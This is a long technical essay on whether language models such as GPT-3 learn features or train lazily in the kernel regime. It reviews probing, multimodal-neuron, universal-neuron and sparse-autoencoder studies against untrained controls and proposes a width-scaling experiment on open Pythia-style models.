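In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for similar representations in large language models. They ran the names of places, people and works through Meta's Llama-2 models, saved the representation of each name's last token, and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from it. For the model with 70 billion parameters, R² was 0.911 for places around the world, 0.864 for places in the United States and 0.885 for the release dates of songs, films and books. It was only 0.359 for places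 in New York City, many of which are obscure. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

None of these comparisons includes an untrained Llama, so we don't know how much better a probe does on the trained model than on an untrained one. The difference could be smaller than the scores suggest, because place names contain clues about location. A probe on a random network could learn that places with "San" or "Los" in their names are often in California or Latin America, and that "County" suggests the United States.

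Gurnee and Tegmark ran other checks that partly make up for this. They removed countries from the probe's training data, then tested the probe on places in those countries. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the correct location, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they left out a place's country. The probe put places in roughly the right direction but not the right position, and the researchers call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space. When they left out a New York borough, the error was 0.433, close to chance.

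The comparison with the Pythia models is more useful. Pythia's scores were much lower than Llama-2's, even though the largest Pythia model in the study has 6.9 billion parameters and the smallest Llama-2 has 7 billion. Random networks of similar size should give similar scores, so the large gap suggests that training matters. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the gap arose because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. But the two families also split words into tokens differently, which could account for some of the gap.

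*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used a more flexible probe on the same release dates and American places. The method searches for curved functions of the year that a linear probe can predict from Llama-2's representations, rather than fitting the year itself. This could reveal structure that a straight line misses, but it is also more likely to find patterns in an untrained network, so the control matters more.

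### Could the detectors already exist in a random network?

If random networks perform so well, they might contain useful detectors before training begins. In a 2021 LessWrong discussion, a commenter questioned whether a large random network is really so unlikely to contain a car detector, citing research on "lottery tickets", small subnetworks inside a larger random one. The original lottery ticket hypothesis was that some of these subnetworks could match the full network's performance if trained alone. Later researchers found subnetworks that performed well with their random weights unchanged, once the other connections were removed.

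In a related test, Zhong and Andreas (2024, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*) froze the middle layers of a transformer at their random initial values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors, and the readout, which turns the last representation into a prediction. Their transformers had two layers of width 1,024. The table gives the median accuracy over ten random initializations.

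| Task | Everything trained | Embeddings and readout trained | Only readout trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Recalling the value that followed a marker | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding two 10-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The middle column shows that random layers can carry out a surprising range of computations. Some of the models with trained embeddings and random layers resembled fully trained ones. For modular addition, the number embeddings formed a circle, as they do in ordinary transformers. According to Zhong and Andreas, training the embeddings steers the representations into a small subspace in which the random layers happen to compute the right function.

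But training only the readout amounts to training a linear probe on an untrained transformer, and it failed on three of the four tasks. In modular addition, it got 47.9% of the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. So the untrained network's representations did not contain the detectors in a form that a linear probe could read. On the fourth task, parentheses, training only the readout did as well as full training, so a probe that scored 92% on this task would not be evidence of feature learning.

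Training the embeddings also changes the representation in every later layer, even if their weights stay fixed, and this counts as feature learning under the definition theorists use. The experiment shows that a network can learn features without training its middle layers, not that the features existed before training.

Random layers were also much worse at storing facts. Zhong and Andreas tested transformers of width 128 on about 262,000 arbitrary associations between pairs of numbers and a third number. The fully trained network memorized 80.5%, while the one with random middle layers memorized only 4.5%. It had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored less per parameter, at 0.41 bits instead of 2.88. On simple children's stories, random transformers had to be much wider than ordinary ones to predict text equally well, and the stories they wrote were grammatical but largely nonsensical.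 Large language models have to store many facts, so their success would be hard to explain with detectors that existed before training.

The lottery-ticket results have a similar weakness as an objection. Choosing which of millions of connections to remove can store a lot of information about the task. Removing connections also changes the sums that enter each unit, so a unit that detects cars in the pruned network may not detect them in the full random network, which is the one a probe would read.

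### What a probe can detect in the kernel regime

Another problem with using probes to test for feature learning is that training can make a previously unreadable property readable even in the kernel regime.

A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion suggested that the features that matter might be combinations of many units, which could change even though no single unit does. The post's author replied that adding up many units also adds up their original values, which would be much larger than the change. The author later conceded that the combination that forms the output is an exception. The rest of the argument here is a calculation from Yang and Hu's scalings and does not come from either source.

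In the kernel regime, each of the n units moves by about 1/√n, so the whole change has a length of about √(n × 1/n) = 1. Each unit has a value of about 1, so the representation has a length of about √n, which would be 111 at GPT-3's width. This length is spread over many directions, and the representation has a size of only about 1 along a typical one. The change is therefore small compared with the whole representation, but about as large as the original value in the direction of the change.

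Suppose that before training, the representations of film reviews consist of independent random values that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Training then moves the representations of positive reviews by 1 in some direction and those of negative reviews by 1 in the opposite direction. A probe that reads this direction now classifies 84% of reviews correctly, up from 50% before training. An entry of the feature kernel changes by only about 1/n, so the probe easily detects a change that is practically invisible in the kernel.

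This seems to contradict the earlier point that a ridge probe depends only on the kernel. The explanation is the number of labelled examples. A simple way to find the direction is to average the representations of m labelled reviews after reversing the sign of the negative ones. The average contains the true direction, with length 1, plus leftover random values with a total length of about √(n/m). The cosine of the angle between the average and the true direction is then about

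1/√(1 + n/m).

At width 12,288, a probe would be right about 54% of the time with 123 labelled reviews, 76% with 12,288 and 83% with 122,880. Yang and Hu's result about new output layers keeps the number of examples fixed as the width grows, so in their limit the probe never finds the direction. But real probing studies often have more examples than units. Gurnee and Tegmark used 39,585 places to probe representations of at most 8,192 units, and even the smallest training set in Zhang and Bowman's study had several thousand words for about 1,000 units.

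A gap between a trained model and its control therefore does not rule out the kernel regime. Such hidden changes are most likely for properties that can be read from the model's output. A language model that predicts "are" after plural subjects and "is" after singular ones could have a direction in its last layer that separates plural from singular subjects, even if its training was lazy. Many properties could be read from GPT-3's output, because the model has more outputs than units.

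However, only a limited number of properties can go undetected in this way. If training changes k independent directions by about 1 each, an entry of the feature kernel can change by up to about k/n. In the Othello model, each of the 64 squares has three possible states, so representing the board takes two directions per square, or 128 in total. With n = 512 units, k/n is 0.25, which is a substantial change for a kernel with entries of about 1. This is a rough estimate, because the directions may overlap and the calculation leaves out constant factors. But it suggests that the more properties researchers can read independently from a model, the less plausible it is that the model's training was lazy.

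### What a probing study has to include

A probing study is evidence about feature learning only if it runs the same probe on an untrained control with the same architecture and width. The control should have random word vectors as well as random layers, unless the researcher only wants to know what the later layers add. Testing several random initializations would show how much the control's score varies by chance. For the Pythia models, the control can be the step 0 checkpoint, which is the exact network that training started from.

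The study should also report accuracy for different numbers of labelled examples, including some well below the model's width. With few labels, a probe cannot memorize many words or find the small changes of the kernel regime. If the trained model still did much better than its control, its feature kernel would almost certainly have changed. A control task can separately measure how much the probe relies on memorization.

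The property being probed for should not be obvious from single words, or a probe on a random network will do nearly as well. It should also not be recoverable from the model's next-word predictions, which a researcher can check by training a second probe on those predictions alone. The Othello board meets this second condition fairly well, because a list of legal moves does not determine the colour of every disc.

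## What do multimodal neurons and other interpretable units show?

A single unit that responds to a complex concept is good evidence against the kernel picture, because lazy training can't create such a unit. Researchers have found such units in image models and open language models. But most of these studies lack an untrained control, and one popular method for finding features gets similar interpretability scores on trained and random transformers.

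### Why luck is a poor explanation

Lazy training hardly changes any single unit, so a unit that clearly detects cars after such training must already have detected them at initialization. Evidence from a probe is weaker, because a probe can add up the small changes that lazy training makes in many units.

A random unit is also very unlikely to start out as a detector. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures show spiders, and a random unit's responses are independent of one another. The chance that its ten strongest responses are to the ten spider pictures is 1 in 2.6 × 10²³, so even a search through a million units would almost certainly not find one that does this.

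The responses are not actually independent, because a random network gives similar values to similar inputs. If all the spiders are black shapes on a white background, some random unit may well respond strongly to them. The argument is therefore strongest for a unit that responds to inputs that share a meaning but look different. A photograph of a spider looks nothing like a picture of the word "spider", so a random network would not be expected to give them similar values.

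### Spider-Man and Donald Trump in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described units of this kind in CLIP, a family of OpenAI models. (Interpretability researchers usually call units "neurons".) Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to match pictures from the internet with their captions. The units are in the last convolutional layer of the image encoder, so they respond to a written word only when it appears in a picture.

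The researchers used three methods to find out what a unit responds to. They looked for the dataset images that activated it most, generated new images that activated it strongly, and turned English words into pictures to see which had the greatest effect.

One unit responds to photographs of spiders, people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings and the written word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Many units correspond to regions of the world, responding to place names, local architecture and often the right part of an unlabelled world map. By comparison, a unit in an older image network responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

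Striking examples are easy to pick out from thousands of units, so Goh and colleagues also classified a sample of 50. They judged 76% of these to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. However, they did not classify units from an untrained CLIP, where a person looking for patterns might also find some.

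"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" tested one unit, which responds to Donald Trump, more carefully. The researchers collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, and a person who could not see the activations sorted the images into categories. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence, and negatively to Martin Luther King Jr. This test measures how often a strong response indicates Trump, but not how many pictures of him the unit misses.

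The strength of the response is also evidence against the unit having arisen by chance at initialization. Vyas and colleagues found that the sums entering the units of untrained image networks follow a bell curve, which practically never produces a value 30 standard deviations from its centre. The unit also had counterparts in every CLIP model that the researchers examined, so chance would have had to produce a unit for the same person in each of them.

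Individual units are also useful for classifying images. Goh and colleagues built a classifier for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet that used only three units per category on average. The correct category was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. It would be good to repeat this test on an untrained CLIP, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what is interpretable.

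Unlike GPT-3, CLIP was trained to match images with captions, which rewarded its image encoder for connecting pictures with words. The researchers also examined an earlier version that OpenAI had trained to predict text instead. They report that its features seemed similar, but these were also in an image encoder.

A model also doesn't need a separate unit for everything it has learned. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, reports that CLIP can often recognize a photograph taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit. They suspect the model represents the city as a direction or in some more complicated way. Failing to find a unit for a concept is therefore not evidence of lazy training.

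### Image concepts in a text model

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) found related units in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that was trained only on text. GPT-J has a width of 4,096, the same as the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters.

The researchers gave GPT-J pictures through an existing system that connects it to BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text. BEIT turns a picture into 196 vectors, one for each patch. An adapter multiplies each vector by a matrix and passes the results to GPT-J in place of words. GPT-J then writes a caption. The system's developers trained the adapter on captioned images but left GPT-J's weights unchanged.

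Schwettmann and colleagues scored each unit in GPT-J's feedforward layers by its contribution to a word in the caption, such as "horse":

score = (the unit's activation) × (slope of the word's logit with respect to that activation).

The score estimates how much the logit would fall if the unit were switched off. To see which words a unit promotes, the researchers multiplied its output weights by the matrix that GPT-J uses to compute logits. One unit in layer 14 was active on the parts of pictures that showed horses, and the words it promoted included "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

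For each picture, they took the 100 units with the highest scores and kept the roughly half that mainly promoted complete English words. They then measured how well the words matched the picture with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to compare the words with the picture, and BERTScore, which compares the words with captions written by people.

| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Units' words, paired with the wrong pictures | 21.74 | 0.363 |
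| Units' words, paired with the right pictures | 23.43 | 0.385 |
| GPT-J's full captions | 23.62 | 0.525 |

The units' words matched the pictures almost as well as the full captions did, as measured by CLIPScore. BERTScore is less suited to this comparison because it compares a list of words with complete sentences.

The researchers also switched off up to 6,400 of the highest-scoring units, about 1.4% of the units in GPT-J's feedforward layers. This reduced the probability of the caption word by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of random units in the same layers had little effect.

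The scores already estimated each unit's effect on that word, so this result is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a logit were the sum of 458,752 random contributions, one from each unit, and typically had a magnitude of 1. Removing 6,400 units at random would change the logit by about 0.1, but removing the 6,400 with the largest contributions would lower it by about 24. A large gap between top-scoring and random units could therefore appear in a random network. The experiment confirms that the scores identify influential units, but not that training gave those units their roles.

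Another possible explanation is that the adapter translates pictures into words before they reach GPT-J. To test this, Schwettmann and colleagues replaced each of the adapter's output vectors with the five tokens whose vectors were closest to it. These tokens matched the pictures no better (CLIPScore 19.17) than tokens chosen the same way for random vectors (19.22).

The adapter doesn't produce recognizable words, but it could still account for the units' responses to pictures. Its training rewarded any input that led GPT-J to the right caption, including inputs that activate a "horse" unit without resembling the vector for "horse". Zhong and Andreas's work on random transformers suggests that a trained adapter could use random layers to perform useful computations.

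However, the adapter doesn't affect which words a unit promotes, because those depend only on GPT-J's own weights. In an untrained GPT-J, a unit would promote an arbitrary set of tokens. If 50 of 50,000 tokens were related to horses, the chance of finding at least four of them in a random set of ten would be about 2 in 10 billion. Finding even one such set among 458,752 units would be very unlikely.

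These word lists are the study's best evidence that GPT-J learned features, although the learning might have happened in the word vectors rather than the units. If pretraining gave "horses" and "ponies" similar output vectors, even a random unit would tend to promote or suppress them together. Testing a model with trained word vectors and random layers would show how much the units add. The comparisons with mismatched pictures and random units can't show this, because they all use the trained GPT-J.

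### The same units in different models

If units got their roles from random initial weights, models with different initial weights should have different units. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 medium models trained with different random seeds. They recorded the feedforward units' activations on 100 million tokens and looked for pairs of units in different models that were active on the same tokens.

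With 98,304 units in each model, some pairs will match fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore also compared each unit with random combinations of the units in the other models:

excess correlation = (best correlation with a unit) − (best correlation with a random combination).

They averaged this over the other four models and called a unit universal if the result was above 0.5. By this definition, 1,253 units (1.3%) in GPT-2 medium were universal. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small both have a width of 768, so width can't explain the difference.

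Random initial weights don't distinguish single units from other directions, so in the kernel regime the excess correlation should stay close to zero. The universal units are therefore evidence that units took on specific roles during training. However, the baseline was a rotated layer of a trained model, not an untrained network. The activation function acts on each unit separately, so units in different models might match slightly better than random combinations even before training. Repeating the comparison on five untrained networks would show how large this effect is.

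Many universal units have a clear meaning. Some respond to one word, and others to medical text or to places in Canada. One is active when the previous token contains a comma. For 18 of the 26 letters, Gurnee and colleagues found a unit that responds most strongly to the letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. These letter units are hard to explain by luck for the same reason as the Spider-Man unit. An untrained GPT-2 receives every token as a separate random vector, so nothing in the vectors connects "b" with "box".

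Universal units are usually inactive but occasionally respond very strongly. The inputs to the other units mostly follow a bell curve, as expected before training. A unit that combines many learned features can also produce a bell curve, so this doesn't mean that 95% or more of the units never changed.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed these units through the training of five GPT-2 small models. The share of universal units was 4.74% after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. So most of the units had their roles by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. The study did not include step 0, so it can't show that they lacked these roles at initialization.

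Nandan and colleagues also found that switching off the universal units changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off the others had little effect. This test avoids the problem with the GPT-J experiment because the researchers chose the units by comparing models, not by estimating their effect on the output. However, they describe the second group as all the non-universal units, about 95% of the total. It is hard to believe that a language model can lose that many feedforward units with so little damage, so this result needs replication.

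### Interpretable features in random transformers

Because so few units in language models have a clear meaning, many researchers look for interpretable directions instead. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on another network's representations. It approximates each representation x as a weighted sum of directions from a long list,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

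where only a few of the weights z are not zero. Each direction d, together with its weight, is called a latent. A researcher can then look for a pattern in the text that activates a latent.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this method needs a trained network. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as the model's width and used 32 at a time. The researchers trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

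- The trained model.
- The step 0 checkpoint.
- A model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each matrix.
- The same kind of random model, but with the trained word vectors.
- The trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per autoencoder, based on the text that activated the latent most. Llama then received passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1.

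For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the version with inconsistent word vectors scored close to 0.5. Random versions of the smallest models had relatively low scores, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Measures of the autoencoders' reconstruction accuracy were also often similar for trained and random versions.

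A likely reason is that a random transformer still gives each token a consistent vector. For the largest model, the autoencoder had 262,144 latents, about five times the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so it had room for latents that respond to a single token. Such latents are easy to explain even if the network has learned nothing. In the step 0 checkpoint, one latent responded to the token "trainers" regardless of its meaning, in passages about tennis coaching, running shoes and medical simulators.

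Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate explanations. These are the best candidates for learned features, because the tokens have a meaning in common but start with unrelated vectors.

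Some studies have found clearer differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. They note that this fits the larger gap in their own smallest models. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who recovered much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They think language differs from chess because a meaningful concept in language often corresponds to a rare word, which a random network preserves. They conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders have found something learned in a trained model, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing learned.

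This result doesn't refute the argument from single units, because a latent is a direction that the autoencoder learned from millions of tokens, and such a direction can exist in a random network even if no unit is selective. It does show why interpretability scores need to be compared with scores from an untrained network. The problem could affect single units too, since a random unit may by chance respond most strongly to some common token.

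### Random directions in trained models

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a different control. The researchers used trained language models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, and kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. One version had random directions and learned only when to use them. A second let the directions move but kept them close to their random starting values, because the researchers suspected that ordinary autoencoders might also move little from their starting values during training. A third fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent.

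| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Autoencoder with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading properties from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one property without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reconstructed about 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth recovered 43% of the features.

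These experiments show that a latent can be interpretable, and even useful for changing Gemma's behaviour, without being a feature Gemma learned. Autoencoders are therefore weak evidence about which directions training created, although the model certainly learned something. The experiments don't test whether Gemma learned features, since it was trained in every case.

### What makes a causal test convincing

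A causal effect alone, such as the one in the last row of the table, is not decisive evidence of feature learning, because changing a unit alters the output of a random network too. The effect is informative when it matches what the unit responds to. In an untrained network, a unit's input weights are independent of its output weights, so a unit that happened to detect horses would promote arbitrary words. Lazy training hardly changes either set of weights, so this would still be largely true after it. A single unit that detects horses and also strongly promotes the word "horse" is therefore much better evidence of feature learning than one that only detects them.

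A convincing test would choose units by what activates them, change their activations, and measure the effect on the output. It would also compare this effect with that of changing other units of similar strength, and repeat the procedure on an untrained control. Goh and colleagues did something close to the intervention. They raised the activation of units associated with emotions while CLIP processed a blank image, and the scores for the corresponding emotion words increased. However, they had chosen these units partly by their estimated contribution to those scores.

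Gurnee and colleagues had a clearer prediction to test. One unit in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. They suspected that it controlled the model's confidence through the final normalization layer. If the unit adds a large vector that barely affects the logits directly, normalization shrinks everything else, and the logits move closer together. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and halving them gives 73% and 27%.

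When the researchers fixed the unit at higher activations, the predictions became less certain, but the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. They used twenty random units from the last two layers as a comparison. Another unit, with output weights pointing in nearly the opposite direction, made the predictions more certain. The researchers caution that higher activations sometimes had the reverse effect, so the model may not use the first unit simply to express uncertainty.

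The size of the unit's weights is also evidence of learning, and checking it doesn't require an untrained model. GPT-2 medium has a width of 1,024, so each unit starts with 1,024 random output weights. At that point, the norm of these weights typically varies by only about 2% from one unit to another. If a unit's output weights are much larger than its neighbours', they must have grown during training, which is incompatible with a regime in which weights barely move.

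## What experiment would settle the question?

A decisive experiment would change how a language model is trained instead of only examining the finished model. A researcher could force a copy of the model to learn lazily and compare it with the original, or train the same architecture at many widths and check whether representations change less during training in wider models. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-3, but open models of moderate size would be enough to test the rival predictions.

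### Forcing a network to be lazy

Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying a network's output by a large constant α makes its training lazy. They first subtract the initial output, so that it starts at zero, and divide the loss by α². The multiplier makes the gradient α times larger and the division makes it α² times smaller, so each weight moves 1/α as far as usual.

Simon and colleagues' network of width 200 shows how strong the effect is. It computes

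f(x) = α × (a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a₂₀₀φ(w₂₀₀·x)) / 200,

where φ turns negative sums into zero, so the output is α times the average contribution of a unit. To raise the output by 1, the average contribution has to rise by 10 if α is 0.1, but only by 0.033 if α is 30. This explains why the units lined up with their targets at the small multiplier and hardly moved at the large one.

A researcher can't easily know in advance how large α must be. Chizat and colleagues proved that over a fixed training time, the difference between the scaled network and its linearized version shrinks like 1/α. For squared error, their bound also grows with the square of the number of steps. GPT-3 took about 100,000 steps, so the bound would guarantee laziness only for an α far above 10 billion, leaving aside constants that depend on the network. The bound is probably very pessimistic, but without a tighter one, a researcher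 has to check that the network became lazy.

The alternative is to train the linearized network itself, which is lazy by construction. Gradient descent can do this with a small multiple of the usual compute per step, without computing the kernel explicitly. Linearization also avoids a rounding problem with output scaling, which subtracts two nearly equal numbers and multiplies the difference, along with any rounding error, by α.

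### Kernels against networks

Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary and lazy versions of two widened image networks on CIFAR-10. The ordinary versions classified 89.7% and 91.0% of new photographs correctly, and the lazy versions 61.7% and 56.7%. The lazy versions also got only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training examples right. Gradient descent learns some parts of the task extremely slowly in a linearized network, so part of the gap reflects unfinished training rather than poor features. Two older methods with fixed features reached 82.3% and 84.2% on the same task. Comparing a network with its lazy version can therefore overstate the value of feature learning.

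In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues investigated when a useful kernel appears during training. They trained image networks normally, then linearized them and continued training. In a full run of 200 passes through the data, switching after three or four passes gave at most a third of the error of linearizing from the start, and switching after 30 to 90 passes matched ordinary training.

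Some of this improvement could come from the linearized network keeping what the original had already learned to predict. To remove this advantage, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, took only the kernel from a trained network and used it to learn the task from scratch. The kernel did about as well as the network, even when they fitted it to fresh examples, so training had improved the kernel itself.

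Fort and colleagues report that the kernel changes rapidly at first and then at a slow, constant speed, while Vyas and colleagues found that the kernel's test error fell at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because an error that halves each time the training time quadruples also falls quickly at first and slowly later. However, Vyas and colleagues' network behaved much like its initial kernel for the first 140 batches, so even a network that later learns features can start out lazy.

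Vyas and colleagues also measured how quickly test error falls as the training set grows, using the task of telling dogs from horses in small artificial images. With m training examples, the error was roughly proportional to 1/m^β, where β was 0.307 for the network and 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel. Ten times as much data would cut the network's error by 51% and the kernel's by 39%. The error fell even more slowly for the kernel of the finite network at initialization, with β = 0.185. This comparison is more informative than accuracy at a single training-set size because the ranking of two methods can depend on how much data they receive.

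They then varied the width under the NTK parametrization, which guarantees that a wide enough network matches its kernel. With 4,000 training examples, widening the network first reduced the error and then raised it towards the kernel's. The rise was clearer in a second task, with 1,000 pictures of house numbers and widths up to 4,096. The GPT-3 models did not show this harm from extra width. But the widest network in the second task had about four units of width per training example, while GPT-3 had 24 million tokens per unit of width. If the amount of data relative to width is what matters, GPT-3 might have been far from its kernel limit even under the NTK parametrization.

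Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, varied the output multiplier across ten orders of magnitude and tuned the learning rate for each value. Their networks included vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. Once the multiplier was large enough, raising it further did not change the loss curve, which indicates that the networks had reached the lazy limit. The researchers believe they are the first to show this for transformers on large datasets.

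Networks with small multipliers matched or outperformed those at the standard setting if they trained long enough. At the smallest multipliers, the loss first stayed almost flat for a long time while the representations aligned with the task. A network that is learning features can therefore appear to be learning nothing in a short experiment.

All of these comparisons used images or artificial data. The closest equivalent for language is Malladi and colleagues' work on RoBERTa, but they studied fine-tuning of a model with 125 million parameters, not pretraining. Comparing a pretrained language model with a lazy counterpart would fill this gap.

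### Complications with Adam

The usual method for making a network lazy fails for language models because it is designed for SGD. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a one-layer transformer of width 128 that learned addition modulo 113. Earlier work had explained grokking as a change from lazy to feature-learning training, partly because networks with a larger output multiplier α took longer to generalize. The earlier experiments divided the learning rate by α², which is correct for SGD with squared error.

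However, Adam cancels the increase in the gradient that the multiplier causes, so dividing the learning rate by α² makes the steps α² times smaller. The smaller learning rate also weakens AdamW's standard weight decay. Singh and colleagues found that a larger α delayed generalization when they divided the learning rate by α², but sped it up when they kept the learning rate fixed.

Under Adam, a good lazy counterpart needs a learning rate proportional to 1/α. Each step moves a weight by about the learning rate, and the multiplier then enlarges the effect on the output by α. A rate proportional to 1/α therefore keeps the change in the output constant while the weights move 1/α as far, which is what laziness requires. If the learning rate stays fixed, the weights move as far as usual and the network isn't lazier, and if it falls like 1/α², the output changes too slowly.

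Singh and colleagues also found that the effective rank of the representations changed throughout training, and concluded that the transformer learned features from the start. This is evidence against a purely lazy first phase, although a change in effective rank doesn't show how far the representations moved.

With cross-entropy loss, the lazy counterpart may also fail to stay lazy, even with a large multiplier α. Atanasov and colleagues found that when they trained such networks with SGD, there was a range of learning rates at which the loss first shot up and then recovered. The network moves to a region where its output is less sensitive to the weights, which changes its kernel. A researcher should therefore measure the lazy counterpart's representations too, instead of trusting the value of α.

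### Why GPT-3 itself is out of reach

OpenAI has kept GPT-3's initial and final weights private and has withdrawn the original models from its public interface. Even when the models were available, the interface returned text and some token probabilities, but not hidden activations. If OpenAI still has both sets of weights, it could measure how much the hidden activations changed during training by running a few thousand sentences through the initial and final networks, which would take little computation.

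Outsiders can't replace this measurement with an exact kernel version of GPT-3. Each of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens is a training example, so the table of comparisons between examples would have

(3 × 10¹¹)² = 9 × 10²²

entries, even if each token had one possible output instead of 50,000. At two bytes per entry, it would take up 180 billion terabytes. Solving the resulting equations by a standard method would take about m³/3 = 9 × 10³³ operations for m tokens. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so the kernel would need roughly 30 billion times as much computation.

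For a million tokens, the table would shrink to 10¹² entries, or a manageable two terabytes. But a million tokens is only 1/300,000 of GPT-3's training data, and Vyas and colleagues' results suggest that a comparison on so little data would understate the difference. A linearized network doesn't need the table, so it is the more practical counterpart for a language model.

EleutherAI's Pythia models are the best existing substitute, because they have public checkpoints from step 0 onwards and widths from 128 to 5,120. Researchers could repeat the kernel comparison on a small Pythia model by taking its kernel at step 0, step 512 and the end of training. They would then train each kernel from scratch on the same text. If the later kernels predicted new text much better than the step 0 kernel, that would show that pretraining had improved the kernel.

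The published Pythia models are less suitable for measuring the effect of width, because their depth and learning rate also change. Someone would have to train new models to isolate the effect of width.

### A protocol for an open model

The new models could use Pythia's design and training data, with everything except width held fixed:

- Each model has 12 layers and a width of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096. This is a 16-fold range, as in the GPT-3 family. The vectors inside the attention heads keep 64 numbers, and wider models get more heads.
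- All models read the same 20 billion tokens in the same order, in 40,000 batches of half a million tokens. Weight decay is off, because it could move the weights of a lazy network.
- Three series start from identical settings at width 256 and then follow different scaling rules. One uses the standard initialization and lowers the learning rate like 1/n⁰·⁸³, as OpenAI roughly did for GPT-3. Another uses μP. The third uses the standard initialization and lowers the learning rate like 1/(n√n), which leads to the kernel regime under Adam.
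- Each series is repeated with three random seeds, and the researchers save every model's initial weights.

The five models in one series would have about 4 billion parameters in total. Training all nine sets would take about 1.4% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

The μP and kernel series calibrate the measurements, because we know from theory that in the infinite-width limit the μP series learns features and the kernel series doesn't. If a measure doesn't distinguish these two series at the widths tested, it can't be used to classify the GPT-3-style series either.

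The researchers would choose one token from each of 10,000 passages the models had not seen, and record its representation after the word vectors and after each layer. They would rescale the representations to a standard size, as the next layer does, and then calculate the relative change in activations and in the feature kernel for each layer. They would also calculate the effective update of each weight matrix, since a lazy layer can pass on changes from the layers below.

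To find the trend with width, they would fit

change = C/nʳ

to the four smaller widths and test the prediction at 4,096. In the kernel regime, r is ½ for the activations, and under full feature learning it is 0. If each measurement had a random error of 5%, the standard error of r would be about 0.03, which is small enough to separate the two.

Two further controls would show what purpose the changes in the representations serve. At the three smallest widths, the researchers would train linearized counterparts on the same text, trying several learning rates for each. They would also train ordinary models on text with all the words shuffled. If the representations changed as much on shuffled text as on normal text, the researchers could infer little about language learning from the size of the change, and they would need probes with an untrained control to find out what the representations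 encode.

The table shows what each account predicts as width rises from 256 to 4,096. In the mixed case, the word vectors become lazy while the deeper layers keep learning.

| Measurement | Kernel regime | Feature learning in every layer | Mixture by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the word vectors | Falls to a quarter or less | Stays about the same | Falls to about a tenth |
| Change in deeper representations | Falls to about a quarter | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |
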